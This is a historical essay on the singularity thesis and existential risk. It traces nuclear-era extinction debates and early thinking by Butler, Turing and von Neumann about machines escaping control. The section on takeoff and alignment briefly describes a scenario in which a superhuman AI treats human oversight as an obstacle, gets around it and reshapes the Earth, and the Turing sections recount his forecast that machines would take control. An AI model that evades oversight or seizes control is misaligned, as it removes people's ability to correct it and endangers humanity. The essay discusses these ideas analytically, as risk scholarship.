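# The machine singularity as an existential threat: how the idea arose alongside the fear of nuclear war

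## What the singularity thesis says and what makes a threat existential

The singularity thesis is the claim that machines able to improve their own design could set off technological progress too fast for humans to follow or control. The statistician I. J. Good, a codebreaker in the Second World War, made the classic argument for it in 1965. He argued that a machine better than every human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that its successors would soon far surpass human intelligence. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to the idea in 1983. Some people who accept the thesis hope for an end to disease and poverty, while others fear the end of humanity and often compare that danger to nuclear war.

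### A word from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving regularly. The usual example is 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero and is undefined at zero. A function can also have a singularity where its value is finite. The absolute value of x, for example, has one at zero because its graph has a sharp corner there.

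Some kinds of growth would make a quantity infinite on a definite date. Exponential growth would not, since a population that doubles every ten years is still finite in any given year. For a quantity to become infinite by a certain date, the doublings have to come faster and faster. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives an example. Suppose a machine needs two years to design a successor that runs twice as fast. The successor does the same amount of work in one year, the next machine in six months, and the one after that in three months. The intervals add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, so an endless series of generations fits into four years, and speed passes every finite limit. Chalmers does not expect speed to become infinite, because the laws of physics would stop the series at some point. But he thinks the human brain is probably nowhere near the physical limits,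 which leaves room for a great deal of growth before machines reach them.

The physical meaning of "singularity" comes from black holes. Stewart Brand's *The Singularity* (1999) explains for general readers that when a large enough star dies, it collapses into an object whose gravity is so strong that not even light can escape. The event horizon is the boundary of the region from which nothing escapes. The singularity lies at the centre, where theory gives matter infinite density and zero volume. Lumen Learning's astronomy text *Black Holes* treats this result as a major challenge to our understanding of matter. Philosophers of physics use a broader definition. *Singularities and Black Holes* (Curiel, Visser and Doboszewski, 2025) defines a spacetime singularity as a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic physical structure.

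Vinge's metaphor draws on both the horizon of a black hole, which an outside observer cannot see past, and its centre, where the known laws of physics fail. Brand quotes the characters in Vinge's novels, who describe the Singularity as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, complains that many people took the word literally, assumed that the idea required something to become infinite, and dismissed it as unphysical. Few if any of the idea's proponents believe in infinite progress.

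### Three claims that share the name

Sandberg counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature and found that most of the discussion fell into three groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had sorted the field in much the same way in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which described a modest claim and a bold one for each school.

Accelerating change is the view associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his 2005 description of a future period of technological change so rapid that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". The modest claim is that technology helps to produce more technology, so the next fifty years will bring more change than the last fifty. The bold version adds that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions, including AI, will arrive.

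Vinge's own claim is about prediction. Humans have always made forecasts as the cleverest creatures on Earth, and minds greater than human would make the future strange in ways that no earlier invention has. In its strong form, the claim is that the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable, since nobody can tell what a superior mind will do without being equally clever. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because knowing where it will move requires playing as well as it does. But the strong form goes too far, since a weak player who cannot predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still safely bet that it will win.

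The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from Good. If intelligence produces technology, and technology can produce greater intelligence, the two form a loop. Writers call this loop recursive self-improvement when an AI system improves the means of making AI and each gain helps to produce the next. The bold form of the idea compares the loop to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies away if each splitting atom causes, on average, fewer than one further split, and multiplies if the average is above one. Yudkowsky proposed that improvements in intelligence could multiply in the same way, with each one setting off more than one other of similar size.

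The modest claims support one another, but the bold ones contradict one another. Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to the year 2099 assumes that the future is predictable, which Vinge denies, and that superhuman designers will not speed up the trend, which Good says they will.

A single industry is enough to show that each claim can be true alone. Imagine three histories of chip design:

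- Human engineers double the speed of chips every two years for a century. Anyone can read the next chip's speed off the chart, and no machine designs anything. Change accelerates, but there is no horizon and no explosion.
- Chips improve by the same small amount each year. At some point a program that humans wrote becomes a better designer than any human, and its chips work for reasons no engineer can follow or foresee. Its owners never set it to improve itself. Prediction has failed without acceleration or a loop.
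- After decades of stagnation, a machine designs a better designer, which designs a better one still. Their only task is to make one chip use less power, and known physical limits show in advance where the series must stop. This is an explosion with no long trend behind it and no mystery about where it leads, although while it lasts it brings an acceleration of its own.

The middle history is close to a model Sandberg calls linear takeover. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low start. People are bad at distinguishing levels of ability below their own, so for years the machines seem to make hardly any progress. Then they cross the narrow human range, and the change looks sudden to observers. Machines could overtake a society in this way without their progress ever speeding up.

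Chalmers treats the intelligence explosion as the core sense of "singularity", whether or not anything goes to infinity. Bostrom, in *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of *Superintelligence*, drops the word and sets aside the "miscellaneous notions" attached to it. In the debate about danger, the singularity usually means a supposed point at which progress, driven by minds greater than human, becomes too fast or too strange for humans to predict or direct. An intelligence explosion is the most discussed route to that point.

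### Takeoff and alignment

None of the three claims implies that the outcome is bad. Chalmers lists both a cure for all known diseases and the end of the human race among the possible results of an intelligence explosion. Much of the argument over which is more likely is about how fast the change would come and what goals the machines would have.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, a mind that far surpasses the best human minds. A slow or soft takeoff would last years, and a fast or hard one perhaps only days. Speed matters because people can correct mistakes only if they have time to notice them. How fast takeoff happens is a separate question from whether AI improves itself, and a forum post titled *What are the differences between a singularity...* gives two examples. Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden jump, has come to think that ordinary human work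 on AI may produce it before the machines start improving themselves. The researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely but predicts a slow takeoff.

The speed of an intelligence explosion depends partly on what has to improve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes gains in AI software, chip technology and chip production. Better software requires training a new model, which takes far less time than building the factories needed to produce more chips. An explosion in software alone could therefore be faster than one that had to wait for new factories.

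Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of extinction risks, *Extinction of the human species* (2025), describes the usual misalignment scenario, in which a system of superhuman ability treats human oversight as an obstacle, gets around it, and then alters the Earth's environment on a large scale for some purpose of its own. Humanity dies out as a side effect, so the scenario does not require a machine that hates people. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that many AI scientists regard alignment as a key challenge, but also that many leading researchers consider such an outcome highly unlikely.

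### What makes a threat existential

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition therefore also covers the risk that humanity will be confined to subsistence farming forever, even with a great many people alive.

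A global catastrophic risk is a risk of enormous harm across the world, whether or not humanity could recover. The term has no agreed threshold. One proposal that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites sets the minimum at ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation sets it at the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. The category includes human extinction, but most global catastrophes would fall well short of that.

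Nuclear war shows the difference most clearly. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that more than five billion people could die after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, most of them from hunger, as smoke from burning cities dimmed the sun and crops failed for years. Reisner and colleagues expect less soot and a milder outcome. On the higher estimate, some three billion people would survive, roughly the population of the world in 1960. If they or their descendants rebuilt civilisation, the war would be the worst event in recorded history but not an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. If civilisation never recovered, the war would be an existential catastrophe because of its effect on everyone who might have lived later, even though most of the harm to people alive at the time would be the same.

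That makes the classification depend on events long after the war, and philosophers have not settled how to handle this. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to judge a catastrophe by its eventual outcome or by the prospects at the time. If the three billion survivors had an even chance of rebuilding, nobody judging by the outcome could say for centuries whether the war had been an existential catastrophe. If we judge by the prospects at the time, the war might count as one immediately because it halved humanity's prospects.

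The word "potential" is also contentious. Critics whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites object that Bostrom's picture of a desirable future owes much to transhumanism, the movement for enhancing human beings through technology, and that most people alive would probably not share it. The United States Congress avoided this difficulty in a 2022 statute, printed in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. The statute defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, which excludes a permanent collapse with survivors.

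For Bostrom, a threat can be an existential risk even if humanity would probably survive it, as long as nobody can be sure of that. He therefore included an all-out war between the Cold War superpowers but not a smaller nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. ÓhÉigeartaigh, writing more than twenty years later, thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would badly weaken humanity's ability to cope with whatever came next.

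### A weapon and a process

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening an unacceptable reply. It works by influencing an opponent's decisions, so the opponent must believe the threat and care about what the reply would destroy. Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, is the condition in which either side can destroy the other even after being struck first. Missile submarines did much to create that condition, because an attacker could not hope to find and sink them all. By this logic, mass shelters and missile defences look dangerous, because a government that expected to survive the reply would have less reason to hold back. Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, coined the phrase "mutual assured destruction" in 1962 and meant the acronym as a criticism.

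Deterrence is poorly suited to a runaway machine. Nuclear weapons kill when people launch them, whether on purpose or after a false alarm, and those people have cities of their own to lose. People would start an intelligence explosion for other reasons, probably in the hope of great benefits, and the fear is that it would continue after they wanted it to stop. Threatening them might persuade them not to begin, but it is much less clear what anyone could threaten once the process was under way. The two dangers also overlap, since ÓhÉigeartaigh lists AI's contribution to military escalation among the ways it could lead to catastrophe. Chalmers names nuclear war among the disasters that could prevent an intelligence explosion, because it might set technology back so far.

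Public statements nevertheless group the two together. Congress named nuclear war and threats from "emerging technologies" in the same sentence of its 2022 definitions, along with asteroids and supervolcanoes. A year later, many leading technologists signed an open letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The pairing is strange because a superintelligence beyond human control, which some warn might leave no survivors, has never existed. Nuclear weapons have already destroyed two cities, but a war fought with them would probably leave survivors.

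## 1942 to 1985: nuclear weapons make human extinction a practical question

The idea that humanity might vanish for good while the universe carries on is only about 250 years old, though people have always told stories about the end of the world. *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (Moynihan, 2020) recounts how ancient philosophers wrote of catastrophes that wiped out whole peoples. These philosophers also believed that whatever nature lost would eventually return. Plato, for example, described cataclysms as part of an endless cycle. European writers began to speculate about human extinction as a natural event in the 1750s, but many still assumed that humans would evolve again. Baron d'Holbach was among the first to deny this, writing in the 1770s that the end of the Earth would end our species forever.

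In 1773 the astronomer Joseph Lalande calculated how likely a comet was to hit the Earth. In 1844 the Russian writer Vladimir Odoevsky imagined humanity blowing itself up after exhausting its resources. But at the time nobody could stop a comet or had explosives on the scale Odoevsky imagined. Nuclear weapons meant that officials might have to consider extinction when making a decision, and the first such decision came up before anyone had built a bomb.

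### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In July 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley, California, to discuss the theory of nuclear weapons. Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski were among them, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). The group was considering a bomb in which splitting heavy atoms would produce enough heat to fuse light ones. Teller asked whether the heat might also fuse nitrogen in the air. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the meeting, took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, and they discussed the danger at a lakeside house in Michigan. Meanwhile, Bethe made a first estimate and found the reaction extremely unlikely.

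Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the fullest version of the calculation in a secret report in 1946, the year after the first nuclear test. As Wiescher and Langanke explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), hot air gains energy from fusion and loses it through radiation. A reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy than it loses, so the three physicists compared the two rates at every temperature.

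They deliberately overstated the energy gained from fusion. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse in several ways, but they assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of the most dangerous likely reaction. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they also assumed that any two that touched would fuse. Very hot air loses energy because its electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and these X-rays escape through the air, which is transparent to them.

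"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" called the ratio of energy losses to gains the "safety factor". It was in the thousands at lower temperatures but fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at roughly a hundred billion degrees. That temperature was far beyond the reach of any bomb, since the air around a nuclear explosion reaches a few million degrees. The paper also put the necessary radius of the hot region at 57 metres, because fast particles would escape a small region before they could heat anything. Heating that much air to the danger point would have taken more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, even at perfect efficiency, whereas the bomb in the first test contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

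Even so, the three ended by calling for more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions, and the results showed that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than the report had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated what it would take to ignite the Earth and showed that the danger had never existed. Igniting the oceans would take twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as seawater contains, plus an explosion of twenty million megatons.

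It is harder to say whether the scientists had good enough reason to believe this in 1945. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan recounts the best-known story about their reasoning, from an interview Compton gave the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. Compton told her it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Buck also reported that he approved the test after calculations put the odds of disaster at "slightly less" than some acceptable figure. Horgan gives that figure as one in three million, while Nautilus gives it as three in a million, nine times higher.

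Bethe rejected the story. He wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance of igniting the air. He told Horgan in 1991 that at the test he had worried only that the bomb might fizzle. The physics supports Bethe on the danger. The 1946 report also gives him some support on the number, since it contains a ratio of energies and no probability. Turning that ratio into odds would require an estimate of how likely the calculation was to be wrong.

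Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, thinks this likelihood was too high. He cites Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test. Los Alamos expected a yield of five megatons and got three times as much, because its scientists had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. They had spent longer on that calculation than on the one about the atmosphere, and they knew more about fusion by then. Ord also points out that secrecy prevented outside review, and that the scientists wanted a bomb for their own side. He suggests a second team should have worked on the problem independently.

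An error as large as Castle Bravo's would not have changed the answer in 1945, because the margin at realistic temperatures was so wide. But the 1954 error came from overlooking a reaction, and a wide margin on known reactions does not protect against one that has been missed. The 1946 report left open this kind of risk, allowing a "distant" chance that the air might burn in some less simple way. German scientists apparently left a similar question open. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg gave no final answer when Speer asked whether a fission reaction was certain to stop.

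### From the Doomsday Clock to the Russell–Einstein Manifesto

Until the war ended, a few people with security clearances had kept this subject to themselves. Some of them then set out to make it public, and in 1945 veterans of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago. For the cover of the June 1947 issue, the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock with its hands at seven minutes to midnight, a time she chose largely because it looked good. In 1949, after the first Soviet nuclear test, the editor Eugene Rabinowitch moved the hands to three minutes to midnight, and the Doomsday Clock became a way to show how the danger was changing. Its editors did not move it during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, probably the most dangerous weeks of the Cold War, because the crisis was over before they could respond.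 The Clock's time has never been calculated, although it looks as if it is. Its keepers now consider other technologies too, including AI.

At Los Alamos, Reines (1947) estimated in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* how many explosions it would take to contaminate the air worldwide. Three years later Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, described on American radio a weapon that could kill everyone. The many neutrons from a hydrogen bomb would turn a casing of ordinary cobalt into cobalt-60, which has a half-life of a little over five years. That is long enough for the wind to carry the dust around the world and short enough for the radiation to be intense. Szilard estimated that about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen would supply enough neutrons.

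Szilard meant the cobalt bomb as a warning, and no country is known to have built one. His estimate depended on the dust spreading fairly evenly, whereas real fallout comes down in patches, mostly with rain. But his argument introduced the idea of a weapon designed to kill everyone, which ordinary nuclear war might do by accident.

Castle Bravo made fallout a public issue because its dust fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and one of them died. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London. Albert Einstein had signed it in the last days of his life, and nine other scientists also signed. The manifesto reported that experts feared a war with many hydrogen bombs would bring "universal death", quickly for a minority and slowly for everyone else. The signatories admitted that nobody knew how far lethal dust would spread, but observed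 that "the men who know most are the most gloomy".

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto argued that a treaty against hydrogen bombs would not be enough, because both sides would start making them again as soon as war broke out. It therefore urged governments to give up war itself. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both blocs met from 1957 onwards. Its forecast that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race has held up less well. In 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the human species would probably survive a war of 10,000 megatons. In 1955, the same year as the manifesto, the mathematician John von Neumann published an essay about the dangers of technology in general, which belongs with the early debate about machines.

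### Herman Kahn counts the survivors

Herman Kahn dismissed talk of universal death. He was a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, and in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he argued that some nuclear wars could be far worse than others. A table headed "Tragic but distinguishable postwar states" matched the number of American dead with the time the economy would need to recover. Recovery would take one year after two million deaths, ten years after twenty million, and a century after 160 million, almost nine-tenths of the population.

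If the outcomes differed that much, preparing for war could save tens of millions of lives, so Kahn recommended shelters and civil defence. Many readers were horrified, and some thought such calm tables made war more likely. A more technical weakness was that Kahn assumed the countryside would go on producing food and small towns could rebuild the cities. He had considered fallout on farmland, but nobody had yet worked out what the smoke would do to the weather.

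Kahn also invented the doomsday machine, a hypothetical device deep underground that could destroy all human life, to show where deterrence led if people valued nothing else. A computer would connect it to sensors across the United States and set it off automatically if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. The machine would be a terrifying and relatively cheap deterrent, and an enemy could not hope that an American president would lose his nerve, because no president would be involved. Kahn still rejected it, because any failure would kill too many people and nobody could stop the machine once its conditions were met.

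The machine's advantage and the objection to it both come from taking the decision away from people. Kahn believed that no government would build one. The Soviet Union later built a system that faintly resembled it, called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Perimeter was designed to send launch orders to ordinary missiles if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to take the last step.

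### Three false alarms

Real warning systems had meanwhile come to depend on computers. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes officers had checked the original satellite and radar data and found no missiles. The attack on the screens was a training scenario that had got into the live system.

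On 3 June 1980 the screens again showed missiles, in numbers that kept changing, and bomber crews started their engines. A failed chip worth less than a dollar had put twos in a message where there should have been zeros. The same fault set off another alarm three days later.

The third case occurred in the Soviet Union on the night of 26 September 1983, when a satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles. He also knew that the system was new, and ground radars had detected nothing. The system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust.

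None of these episodes reached a leader who had to decide whether to launch, and Petrov had no missiles under his command. In each case people checked the warning against other information and rejected it. But a missile takes only about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and both sides had plans to fire before the enemy's warheads arrived. A president might have had less than ten minutes to decide, with little to go on except the computers' reports. Although the computers had no authority to start a war, in worse circumstances their errors could have determined whether one began.

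### Nuclear winter

Until the early 1980s most estimates of the dead counted blast, fire and radiation. Then scientists found a way for a nuclear war to kill people in countries that no bomb had touched. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) sets out the chain of causes:

- Explosions set cities alight. If there is enough to burn, separate fires can merge into a firestorm with a powerful column of rising air.
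- The column carries soot upwards. In the lower atmosphere, rain and contact with the ground remove it fairly quickly. In the stratosphere, above the weather, it can stay for years.
- The soot blocks sunlight. Land cools rapidly, the oceans more slowly, and rainfall changes within about two weeks.
- Crops fail in the cold, the dark and the drought.

The study that made nuclear winter famous appeared in the journal *Science* in December 1983. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan modelled a war of 5,000 megatons and found that temperatures in continental interiors would fall to between −15 and −25 °C within weeks. They also found that 100 megatons aimed at city centres would do almost as much damage to the climate, because the damage depended on how much burned. In a companion paper, a group of biologists concluded that they could not rule out human extinction.

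The 1983 model was crude, treating the atmosphere as a single column of air with no winds and no oceans to supply warmth. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a three-dimensional model and found a much milder and shorter cooling, which people soon called "nuclear autumn". They considered the apocalyptic conclusions very improbable, although they still expected terrible famines. The hypothesis lost more credibility in 1991, when Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. Sagan had warned that the smoke might damage harvests across southern Asia, but most of it stayed low, and the serious effects were regional. The oil fires were a poor test of how smoke from a burning city would behave, but they showed that a great deal of smoke can rise without reaching the stratosphere.

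Later climate models revived the fear. In these models, sunlight warms the soot, which then rises higher, and the cooling lasts for years. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues fed such results into models of crops and fisheries. They assumed that international food trade would stop, and counted the people the remaining food could not support by the end of the second year. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites their estimate of more than two billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan, as well as the five billion for one between the United States and Russia. These figures depend heavily on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, who expect less, simulated the fire from a single bomb over part of Atlanta and found that most of the soot stayed below the stratosphere. Supporters of the larger estimates reply that a dense Asian city would burn more fiercely than an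 American suburb.

The National Academies did not settle the dispute. Their committee did no modelling of its own, and its remit excluded fallout. It assessed how much is known about each link in the chain. Scientists understand the climate physics fairly well. They know much less about what burns in a modern city, how much soot rain would wash out, or how people would behave afterwards. The errors multiply, so if four links were each uncertain by a factor of two, the final figure could be sixteen times too high or too low. The National Academies therefore thought it impossible to predict precise outcomes for any given war. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes the scientists as divided.

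The committee also thought that many earlier studies had assumed wars too large for today's arsenals. The world had more than 70,000 warheads at the peak in the 1980s and about 12,500 in 2023. The committee's largest scenario uses 2,000, assuming that each side would fire about half its stockpile. Xia and colleagues estimated five billion deaths from a war using 4,400. Using fewer than half as many warheads would not necessarily halve the deaths, because beyond a certain thickness of smoke, more soot may make little difference.

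### Extinction or catastrophe?

The evidence for a nuclear catastrophe is stronger than the evidence for human extinction. The 2022 study is among the most pessimistic, yet even in its largest war, Australia and New Zealand could still feed themselves. To wipe out the species, a war would have to kill almost everyone in every kind of environment and leave the survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. No published model of a war with present arsenals shows this happening. Ord nevertheless considers extinction through nuclear winter "a live possibility", and the gaps the National Academies found mean that nobody can rule it out. But those gaps are weak evidence that it would happen, and ÓhÉigeartaigh's judgement that direct extinction is unlikely fits the research better.

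In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the journalist Jonathan Schell argued that it would be wrong to wait for better evidence that nuclear war could end humanity. The book appeared before the first nuclear winter study, and Schell relied on an older fear, that nuclear explosions would destroy much of the ozone layer and let in harmful ultraviolet light. He accepted that nobody could prove this would cause extinction. But he argued that while the death of billions would be an immense crime, extinction would also prevent all future generations from being born, and nobody would get a second chance. He concluded that people must treat the possibility of extinction as if it were a certainty, because they have no right to gamble with so much at stake.

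Compton reasoned the same way in his remark about the Nazis, putting the end of humanity beyond comparison with any other loss. The difficulty with this reasoning is that if a small chance of extinction counts as much as a certainty, so does a tiny one, and almost any policy becomes justified if someone can connect it with the end of the world. Schell concluded that nations should disarm and give up their sovereignty. A supporter of nuclear weapons could answer that giving up the weapons might also lead to a world war.

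The philosopher Derek Parfit made the moral point without relying on Schell's rule about risk. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because civilisation might last for many millions of years if humanity survived. Someone who agrees with him can still ask how probable each war is.

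### The features of the nuclear threat

By 1985, nuclear war was the standard example of a danger humanity had made for itself, and anyone who proposed another would have to compare it with nuclear war. The physics was known. Explosions could surprise their designers, as Castle Bravo did, but hundreds of tests had shown what a bomb does. People argued mostly about the consequences of using many at once.

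The materials for a bomb were scarce. Ord calculates that separating the right kind of uranium took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget, and that at its peak the project employed one American in a thousand. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about nine-tenths of the world's high-grade ore. Enriching uranium has since become easier. *Nuclear Weapon Risks Briefing* (2025) cites an estimate by the physicist R. Scott Kemp that an enrichment plant can now fit in a space the size of a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost about $20 million. Even so, only states are known to have built nuclear weapons, and nine have them today.

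A war would also need a human decision, which deterrence can influence. The false alarms exposed the main weakness of deterrence, which is that a leader who wants to avoid war may still fire after being told, wrongly, that the enemy's missiles are already in the air. If deterrence failed, there would probably be survivors to rebuild, so it was sensible for Kahn to estimate how long recovery would take, even though the times in his table may have been far too hopeful.

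## 1950 to 1960: Turing, von Neumann and Wiener on machines out of control

The fear that machines might take control from their makers is older than nuclear weapons. Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, wrote about it in 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. The mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both cited Butler when they discussed computers that could learn.

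### Samuel Butler's evolving machines

*Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler's letter to the Christchurch newspaper the *Press*, treated machinery as a new kingdom of life. Butler thought that machines survived according to their usefulness to humans, much as animals and plants survived by natural selection. Machines had advanced from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, while living things had changed very slowly. People were also giving machines the power to regulate themselves, and Butler expected this power to do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He concluded that humans would become the inferior race over the ages.

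Butler expected humans to survive as domestic animals. The machines would need people to build, feed and repair them, so they would probably treat us as well as we treat horses and dogs. This protection would last only until machines could reproduce without help. Butler noticed that machines already helped to make other machines, but he thought they were a long way from doing it alone. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and said that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

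It is hard to tell how much of this he meant. He recalled in the *Preface to the Revised Edition* of his novel *Erewhon* (1872) that the letter was the earliest writing that went into the book. The people of Erewhon have destroyed most of their machines because a professor convinced them that machines would one day supplant humanity. Some reviewers thought Butler was mocking Darwin. He denied it in the *Preface to Second Edition* and hinted that the chapters on machines were an example of the "specious misuse of analogy".

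The analogy does not explain how machines would come to want anything other than to obey. If people keep the machines that serve them best, selection should favour obedient ones. Butler's point about dependence is stronger, because people can become unable to do without a machine even if it has no wishes.

### Turing's atomic pile

Turing had worked with I. J. Good to break German codes during the war, and by 1950 he was working on the computer at Manchester University. That year he published *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which his friend Robin Gandy called propaganda. Turing wanted philosophers and scientists to accept that computers could do more than calculate.

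One objection came from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. On this view, a machine given an idea responds briefly and then falls silent, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing (1950) also drew a comparison with an atomic pile, the term then used for a nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing suggested that minds might differ in the same way, depending on how many new ideas each idea produces on average.

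If each idea leads to an average of 0.9 more, the total, counting the first idea, is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With an average of 0.99, the total is 100. With an average of 1.1, the total grows without limit. The fiftieth round would bring about 117 new ideas, and the hundredth nearly 14,000. A small improvement can therefore make an enormous difference if it raises a mind's average above one.

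Turing thought that most human minds were below this critical point, that a "smallish proportion" were above it, and that animals were well below it. The average can't be measured, because nobody has a way of counting ideas. He then asked whether anyone could build a machine above the critical point. He had no evidence for this, and he described the passage as a recitation "tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument.

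The comparison also does not describe an intelligence explosion. In Turing's version one idea leads to others, but the mind does not get better at having ideas. Yudkowsky later applied the same threshold to improvements in intelligence itself. Turing came closer to this elsewhere in the paper, where he wrote that a machine could help write its own programs and predict the effects of changing its own structure. He called these ["possibilities of the near future"]. But he did not suggest that each change would make the next one easier, and he used the large pile to illustrate creativity, even though it ends in destruction.

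Turing proposed building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it. He estimated that sixty people would need fifty years to program an adult mind directly. The teacher could use rewards and punishments for part of the training, but would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". This weakens Lovelace's objection, because someone can train a machine without knowing how to write the instructions it ends up following.

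### Turing's forecast of 1951

Most of Turing's (1951) talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, was about how to educate a machine, but in the last paragraph he assumed "for the sake of argument" that thinking machines were possible and considered the consequences. Intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs. Turing thought these people would have plenty to do trying to keep up, because the machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

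In the talk, Turing did not describe a machine that designs a better machine, give a date, mention extinction or compare the danger with the bomb. He also did not explain how machines cleverer than humans would come to rule them. Such a takeover is plausible because humans dominate other animals largely through intelligence, but the cleverest people seldom run governments. A fuller argument would have to explain why the machines would seek control, or why people would hand it to them. Butler's novel does not explain this either, since the Erewhonians destroy their machines before any takeover.

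Turing's colleagues were more reassuring in public. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) examines a radio series in which five British computer pioneers, including Turing, described their work. Newspapers often called the new computers "electronic brains", but the speakers, with Turing something of an exception, repeatedly told listeners that such machines were unlikely. Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist, stressed that a computer follows its programmer's instructions "literally and blindly". He meant this to reassure listeners, but nine years later Wiener treated it as a reason for alarm.

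### Von Neumann's crisis of technology

John von Neumann had worked on both the atomic and hydrogen bombs, and in 1955 he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. That June he published *Can We Survive Technology?* in *Fortune* magazine, arguing that the bomb was only one part of a larger problem. The Industrial Revolution, he wrote, had depended on having room to expand. Faster transport and communication did little to shorten the time an undertaking took, because human habits and reactions still set the pace. People used the extra speed to work over a larger area, and the expansion absorbed many of the tensions that new technology caused. By the middle of the twentieth century the area affected was approaching the size of the Earth, leaving no room to expand.

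Von Neumann saw this first in war. By 1940 even the larger countries of western Europe were too small to survive a serious military defeat, and only Russia had enough territory to do so. After 1945, better aircraft and communications might have made Russia too small as well, even without nuclear weapons. He expected that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been in 1900.

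He expected other inventions to have effects on the same scale. He thought energy might be free within a few decades. Computers with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes were already performing millions of operations a second with only a few errors a day or week, and he expected them to take over much industrial control and economic planning. He did not discuss machines that might think for themselves, even though he was also working on a theory of automata that included a machine able to build copies of itself, an ability Butler had thought remote.

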